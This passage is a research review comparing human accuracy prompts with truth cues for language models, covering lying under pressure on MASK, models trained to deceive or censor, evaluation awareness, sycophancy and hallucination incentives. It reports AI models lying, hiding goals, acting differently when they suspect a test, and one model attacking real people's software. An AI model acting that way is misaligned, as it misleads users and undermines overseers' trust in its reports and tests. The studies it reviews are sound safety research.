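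For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A reminder to be accurate seems unlikely to elicit an answer that improbable. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 attempts raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

Asking a model whether a proposed answer was true always gave a better ranking of answers than the probability that the model would write the answer itself. A model can therefore recognise some facts that it has trouble producing, as people can recognise a name they could not recall. This may be a reason to prefer cues that ask a model to rate a given claim over general instructions to be truthful.

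In an earlier, simpler test, *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that Llama-3-8B's most likely answer to a set of factual questions was correct 17.2% of the time, but the correct answer was among its five most likely 57.9% of the time. Some of that difference must come from having five chances to be right, so the difference overstates what the model knows.

### Pressure to say something false

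Gekhman and colleagues studied facts that models struggle to produce. A model may also be able to state a fact easily but say something else because the task rewards doing so. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,500 examples. Each pairs a factual claim with a situation that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as drafting a press statement.

The researchers first asked each model about the claim neutrally three times to establish its belief. For yes-or-no claims, they added two indirect questions to check that its answers were consistent. They then compared this belief with the model's answer under pressure and counted a contradiction as a lie. The neutral questions serve the same purpose as the judging group in the human experiments.

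GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that few results have been published for newer models.

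Ren and colleagues then tested two older models with an instruction to be "honest and truthful" before the original prompt. The honesty score rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. As an alternative, they trained small additions to the models that moved their activations towards those seen under honest instructions. This raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, so it worked better than the instruction only in the larger model.

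The score is the proportion of examples without a lie, and evasive replies do not count as lies. A model could therefore gain 12 points by stating more facts, as the retrieval hypothesis predicts, or by avoiding the question more often, as the performance hypothesis predicts. The published gains do not distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its role. Its reports of whether it had lied matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. GPT-4o could evidently work out afterwards which of its statements were false, though this does not show that it was keeping track while it wrote them.

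### Models trained to deceive

An Anthropic study from November 2025 compared ways of making models honest, using 32 testbeds in which they were dishonest in various ways. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, the most effective single method was honesty fine-tuning, which means training a model to answer honestly even when the prompt encourages deception. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, even though the training examples were unrelated to the test topics. Adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Probing, adjusting the models' activations and training a separate honest persona all did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

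An honesty cue can retrieve a concealed belief only if the model has one, and it is uncertain how many of these models knew the truth. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still hold the information that it is blue, but it might instead have come to treat "green" as correct or have learned the phrase as a reflex. *Did you lie?* examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found only limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be concealing.

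The same November 2025 roundup describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes. The model then also admitted to hidden goals when they questioned it, but the training did not stop it from pursuing those goals.

### Models trained to censor

Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects or misstate facts about them, which gives researchers a more natural test. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects like the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models usually gave false or evasive answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so they had the information. The researchers compared the models' answers with more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model.

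Plain honesty prompts, such as "Be completely honest", were less reliable than three other techniques:

- **Examples.** The researchers put 16 of the model's own correct answers to general questions before the sensitive one.
- **Text completion.** They dropped the chat format and gave the model a document that quoted a censored reply and then introduced the answer of an "Unbiased AI", which the model had to continue.
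- **Honesty fine-tuning.** They trained the model on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects.

Fine-tuning had the largest effect on the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Across ten attempts at each question, its answers revealed 26% of the facts before training and 73% after. The training data contained nothing about these subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model. Examples and text completion also worked on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1. However, text completion produced longer answers, which had more room for facts, and no technique removed every falsehood.

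The persona theory would predict the "Unbiased AI" result, since the model gave facts under a new persona that it left out under its usual one. But the model may have retrieved those facts without endorsing them. It may have been predicting what an unbiased source would write, just as the Alignment Research Center's imitating reporter predicts what a person would believe. The answer shows that the model had the facts, but not which version of events it treats as true.

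Other results cast doubt on whether these techniques work by directing a model towards truth. Sixteen answers to random chat questions, unrelated to honesty, also made the models noticeably more truthful. Training on an ordinary set of instructions and replies had a similar effect. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best techniques may simply impair the models' ability to hide information. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a further test on the same 90 questions, using models trained on true or false answers to tasks such as guessing whether an author was male or female. Training on false answers changed what the models said about censored subjects in the same way as training on true ones. These results are a further reason to compare truth cues with unrelated text of similar length.

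### Which techniques beat a plain prompt?

Honesty fine-tuning did best in Anthropic's comparison and was among the best techniques for censored models, but it is the hardest to interpret as a cue because it changes the model. Examples and text completion leave the model unchanged, so their success is better evidence that a different prompt can bring out facts the model already holds.

Adjusting activations has had mixed results. It did worse than prompting and fine-tuning in Anthropic's comparison, but *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that adding an honesty direction raised the honesty rate on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. These studies used different models and different kinds of dishonesty, so their percentages can't be used to rank the methods overall.

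Asking a model to judge text is often more effective than asking it to write honestly. When Casademunt and colleagues showed the Qwen models their own censored answers as if another model had written them, the models classified the answers almost as well as an uncensored model did. This gap between judging and writing resembles the gap between how people judge headlines and what they decide to share.

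Asking for a confession was less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed to inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so a confession can also be a performance.

### A request for accuracy can look like a test

For language models, the counterpart of a demand effect begins when a model recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

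A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic looked for an effect by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated safety tests. A second model judged that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

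A truth cue could strengthen a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Few users ask an assistant to rate the credibility of a notice from 1 to 7 before filling in a form, but researchers routinely do. Ren and colleagues avoided stock names like "Alice" and "ABC Company" in MASK because such names make a prompt look like a test. A truth cue is harder to disguise because it has to mention accuracy.

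A model's suspicion that it is being tested cannot alone explain why it gets better at telling true claims from false ones, because it still needs some way of finding the right answers. But suspicion could explain why the model starts using what it knows, and the gain might then disappear in ordinary use.

Researchers could compare a truth cue with a message that signals a test without mentioning truth, such as "Your response will be scored". If the scoring message worked as well, attention to accuracy would be a poor explanation for the truth cue's effect. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Researchers could also place the truth cue in a realistic request, such as one from a user who explains why a mistake would be serious.

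Suspicion of a test can also make a model less careful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI security evaluation. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it correctly said that an attack would harm real people.

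### How well does each explanation fit?

The retrieval explanation fits best when a model knew a fact but the task led it to leave that fact out. Instructions improved GPT-4o's claims about conspiracy theories and GPT-4's answers about Tylenol without supplying any of the missing facts. Warnings helped much less with fabricated news that models could not check from memory, as expected if cues work by prompting retrieval.

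There is weaker evidence that retrieving knowledge changes what a model does. Rating a message first made two small models more selective, but the belief-action gap and Mythos 5's attacks show that a model can judge correctly and still not act on its judgement.

Extra computation explains less of the effect of general honesty instructions. Turning on reasoning made little difference to the censored models' honesty, although the smaller one kept reasoning even when the researchers tried to switch it off. The techniques that made Qwen3-32B more truthful worked with its reasoning off, so the gains did not depend on extra reasoning. Reasoning made one model more likely to accept false claims when the evidence for them was well written. Extra computation better explains the effect of cues that make a model write something down first, such as a credibility rating or a recalled fact, because the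 model can then use what it wrote when it answers.

Warnings made Gemini-3.6-Flash far more cautious but no better at telling true claims from false ones, so its response to them is best described as a performance of accuracy. The performance hypothesis also predicts that a cue will make models reject true claims that look odd. This is its most distinctive prediction, and it remains largely untested.

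Retrieval is harder to distinguish from a good performance by a knowledgeable character, because both produce true statements. To separate them, researchers would need facts that a model has learned but a careful outsider would not believe. They could train a model on the internal records of an invented company whose public statements are false, then ask it to write about the company with and without a truth cue. If the cue led the model to contradict the public statements, it would have brought out what the model had learned. If the model repeated them more cautiously, it would be imitating a careful outsider.

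## Where does the comparison between readers and models break down?

People and language models can both recognise a false claim when asked about it directly, then pass it on while doing another task. They do so for different reasons. Social rewards distract readers from accuracy, while a model's training may have favoured agreement or guessing over truth. Readers are also free to ignore a reminder to consider accuracy, whereas developers train models to follow one.

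### What competes with accuracy

In the limited-attention model, the prospect of likes or a good joke can distract a reader from accuracy. A chatbot has no followers, but human approval shaped it during training. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce more answers like the preferred ones. People like agreement, so this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user or flatter them. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim when the model would otherwise give a different answer. For example, if a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, a sycophantic model agrees, although it would have answered 6 on its own.

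According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. Developers who train on ratings like these will unintentionally reward agreement.

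Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured agreement in 106 models using everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. Models answered yes more often to "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" than to the same question without the first sentence. The rate of yes answers rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Each choice had two reasonable options and Parikh tested both, so a model's tendency to favour one option cannot explain the rise.

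Training seems to be part of the cause. In OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, a stated preference raised agreement by 19 points before the developers trained it on preferred answers and by 42 points afterwards. Many newer models agree less with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question. But GPT-5.6-Luna had not learned to discount users' preferences in general. It agreed 28 points less with that wording, but 48 points more when the user had "settled on" the name.

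These choices have no correct answer, so they show how much a model defers to the user but not how often it gives up a fact. On medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophancy in about 2% to 3% of single exchanges and 6% to 9% of longer conversations. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy in newer models.

Sycophancy resembles the habit account of human sharing more than the attention account. Past approval produced the behaviour, and it continues without further rewards. A reminder may override the tendency in one conversation, but it will still be there in the next.

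### Guessing and confidence targets

Training can also reward a model for guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who wants the highest score should never leave a blank. The researchers examined ten influential tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use such scores to decide which models and training methods to keep, so they end up selecting for guessing.

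*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

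Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected score for answering at four levels of confidence.

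| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |

A model that is 70% sure should therefore answer when the penalty for a mistake is 1 and decline when it is 3. A plain reminder to be accurate does not specify the penalty, so the model could either answer because it is probably right or decline because it might be wrong. In signal detection terms, a confidence target specifies the criterion for answering, while a reminder at most suggests making it stricter.

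The closest human counterpart of a confidence target is payment for correct answers, which made people better at judging headlines. But a model is not paid, and it has to act as if points that exist only in its prompt mattered.

Language models are poor at using a scoring rule to decide when to decline a question. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would get for declining. All four declined more often as the credit rose, but when it was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, they would have scored higher by declining every question.

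Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. At those penalties, answering improves the expected score only if confidence is above 91%. The model's decisions about whether to answer were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when making these decisions barely changed their behaviour.

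Some of the difficulty may lie in training one model to follow every possible confidence target, a problem that *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes as unsolved by earlier attempts. Models can still act on uncertainty without a stated target. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o was more likely to decline questions when its confidence was low, and it was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

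### Nudges and instructions

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the idea of a nudge in a 2008 book. They defined it as a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes what people do while leaving every option open and the financial incentives much the same. For example, a canteen could nudge people towards fruit by putting it at eye level, but not by banning junk food. An accuracy prompt fits this definition because readers can still share whatever they like after rating a headline. So if they share more accurately, they probably cared about accuracy already.

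That inference does not carry over to a model told to answer truthfully, because developers train models to follow instructions. A model told to write in capital letters will usually do so, but that does not show that it already preferred capitals.

A model's compliance with an instruction can show what it is able to do, as when GPT-4o dropped most of its false claims in support of conspiracy theories after being told to be truthful. But such compliance is mainly evidence of ability, whereas a nudge that works on readers is also evidence of what they prefer.

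Models can respond to wording that leaves a choice open as if it were an order. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 0.75. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point. The models responded to the mention of abstaining but barely to the threshold, even when Moon also gave them the probability that their answer was right.

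Model developers train models to prioritise system instructions, which an application's developer places before the conversation, over users' requests. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites evidence that models do not follow this ranking reliably and that they also respond to signs of authority or expertise. A model instructed to be truthful may therefore disregard that instruction when a confident user wants something else.

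Jiang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues borrowed a headline-rating task from psychology. This task is closer to a true nudge because it includes no instructions about the headlines that follow. The experiment is also well known, so a model may respond the way people reportedly did in published studies.

### How long does a cue last?

On Facebook, researchers detected an effect of accuracy prompts in the first hour but not over three weeks. The effect of a system instruction should in principle last longer, because the model processes the instruction again with every reply, but models follow instructions somewhat less closely as conversations grow.

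Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated 50-turn conversations with 11 models. The user gave one rule at the start, such as that every reply be snarky, and then asked a series of everyday questions. By the last turn, the models' compliance rate had fallen by 26% on average. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, it fell by no more than about 12%. When the user replaced the rule with a new one, compliance returned to its original level but then fell faster than before.

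Part of the decline may have occurred simply because the original rule was missing from the text the models received. When a conversation grew too long for a model to process at once, the researchers gave it only a sliding window of text. But *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes models that correctly recall an instruction late in a conversation and break it anyway. A person who has forgotten an accuracy prompt presumably could not quote it.

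Repetition is the obvious way to make a prompt's effect last, for both readers and models. In the Twitter trial, repeated advertisements kept working for up to 22 days. For models, *DIAL* (2026) compares giving an instruction once with restating it in every turn, and tests a method that adjusts the model's activations throughout. Adjusting activations held up best when the instruction was given only once, and combining the two worked best when the instruction was repeated in every turn.

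The decline may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as random movement within limits instead of a steady decline. SEQUOR's rules concern form and style, which a judge can check in every reply. An instruction to be truthful might fade more slowly, since training already favours true answers to some extent, or faster, since a conversation may offer more reasons to break it. SEQUOR's results can't show which, because a model can follow all of these rules while saying something false.

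### Two meanings of attention

When psychologists say that a prompt directs attention to accuracy, they mean that accuracy becomes one of the few considerations that affect a person's choice. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, attention is a calculation that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the processing of the current one. The network gives each earlier token i a relevance score, sᵢ, and converts the scores into weights:

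weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

The attention weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose an instruction has 20 tokens, each scoring 3 points higher than every token in the rest of the text. The instruction gets 69% of the weight in a context of 200 tokens, but 2% in a context of 20,000.

This looks a little like a limited resource, and some researchers suspect it helps explain why instructions lose their effect. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested this cause. It also cites an argument that transformers lack executive control, the ability to concentrate harder on a task as distractions increase.

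A language model performs many attention calculations in parallel at every layer, and some may keep a strong focus on the instruction however long the text becomes. Attention weights also apply to tokens, not to goals such as truthfulness. A high weight on the word "accuracy" shows that the word influenced the calculation, but not that truth had more influence on the answer than pleasing the user. In the psychological model, by contrast, attending to accuracy means by definition that accuracy counts in the decision.

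Written reasoning is a closer match for human deliberation because it gives a model more steps to work in. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

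Accuracy prompts do not seem to make people deliberate longer. If a truth cue improved a model's answers by making it reason longer, the cue would work differently from the human prompt it was copied from.

### What does a reminder bring a model back to?

The idea that an accuracy prompt redirects people assumes that they already hold beliefs it can direct them back to. A reader who thinks a story is fabricated will probably still think so after a conversation about something else, although people adjust their answers to suit their politics. A model's professed views can change much more within one conversation.

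In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to take a position, had them debate another model or read at length, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. Reading political texts shifted Grok 4's position on 27.2% of political questions. The models' actions also changed. When GPT-5 had to choose between tools that implied different positions, its choices shifted in 40.6% of cases after debate.

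Geng and colleagues did not test people in the same debates, so their figures do not show how much less stable models are than people. Their questions also concerned values and policy, where changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. Models' answers about settled facts are more stable, as Gemma's were on general facts after its conversation about chakras.

Information about the user can also change a model's answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tend to agree with a user more when they have earlier conversations with that user or a stored profile of them.

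This makes it harder to establish what a model believed before a cue. Asking about a claim in a fresh conversation is the equivalent of the judging group in the human experiments, but the model may answer differently forty turns into a conversation with a user who believes the claim, so researchers need to measure both. If the persona theories are right, a cue given late in a conversation may also change which character answers, instead of returning the same character to its earlier view.

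### One cue, many copies

An accuracy prompt affects some readers more than others, but copies of a model have identical internal settings and differ only in their context and some randomness in how they generate words. A false story that fools one copy will probably fool most others that see it in the same context, and a prompt that fails on one copy will fail on many. A prompt that succeeds, or one that makes the model refuse legitimate work, will likewise affect all copies at once.

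Switching to another company's model offers only partial protection against repeating the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

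However, random choice is a weak baseline for judging agreement between models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may agree because the same questions are easy or hard for them, so the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement a researcher expects from unrelated models. People also share misconceptions, and neither set of results includes a human comparison.

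Shared errors also affect research on truth cues. Peng and colleagues' 1,003 digital twins were all GPT-4.1, so their strong response to accuracy prompts is evidence about one model, not a population of a thousand. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistake. This could affect several studies of truth cues that rely on a model to count false claims. Giving the grader web access, as Costello and colleagues did, should reduce the problem.

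### The case for keeping the comparison

Despite these differences, both people and models leave knowledge unused when the task is about something else. Readers do this when they decide what to share, and GPT-5.1 did it when false claims appeared within ordinary tasks. The cause may be a distracting news feed for readers and a trained habit of helpfulness for models, but in both cases researchers can compare direct judgements with behaviour in other tasks and test whether a cue narrows the gap.

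Sycophancy also fits this pattern, because a model that adopts a user's error must have had a better answer available. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study that traced sycophancy to a model's later layers, where agreement with the user overrode facts the model had learned.

Models can also leave information about their own uncertainty unused. Wang and colleagues used each model's stated confidence to apply the correct rule for it, which improved GPT-5-mini's score on the hardest questions from −0.54 to −0.09, still below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They had each model answer twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. With a penalty equivalent to one point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30, where always declining would have scored 0.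 Both answers came from the same model, so the extra information about which answers to trust was already available from it.

The comparison also correctly predicts that a reminder will usually do little for people or models that are already judging accuracy.
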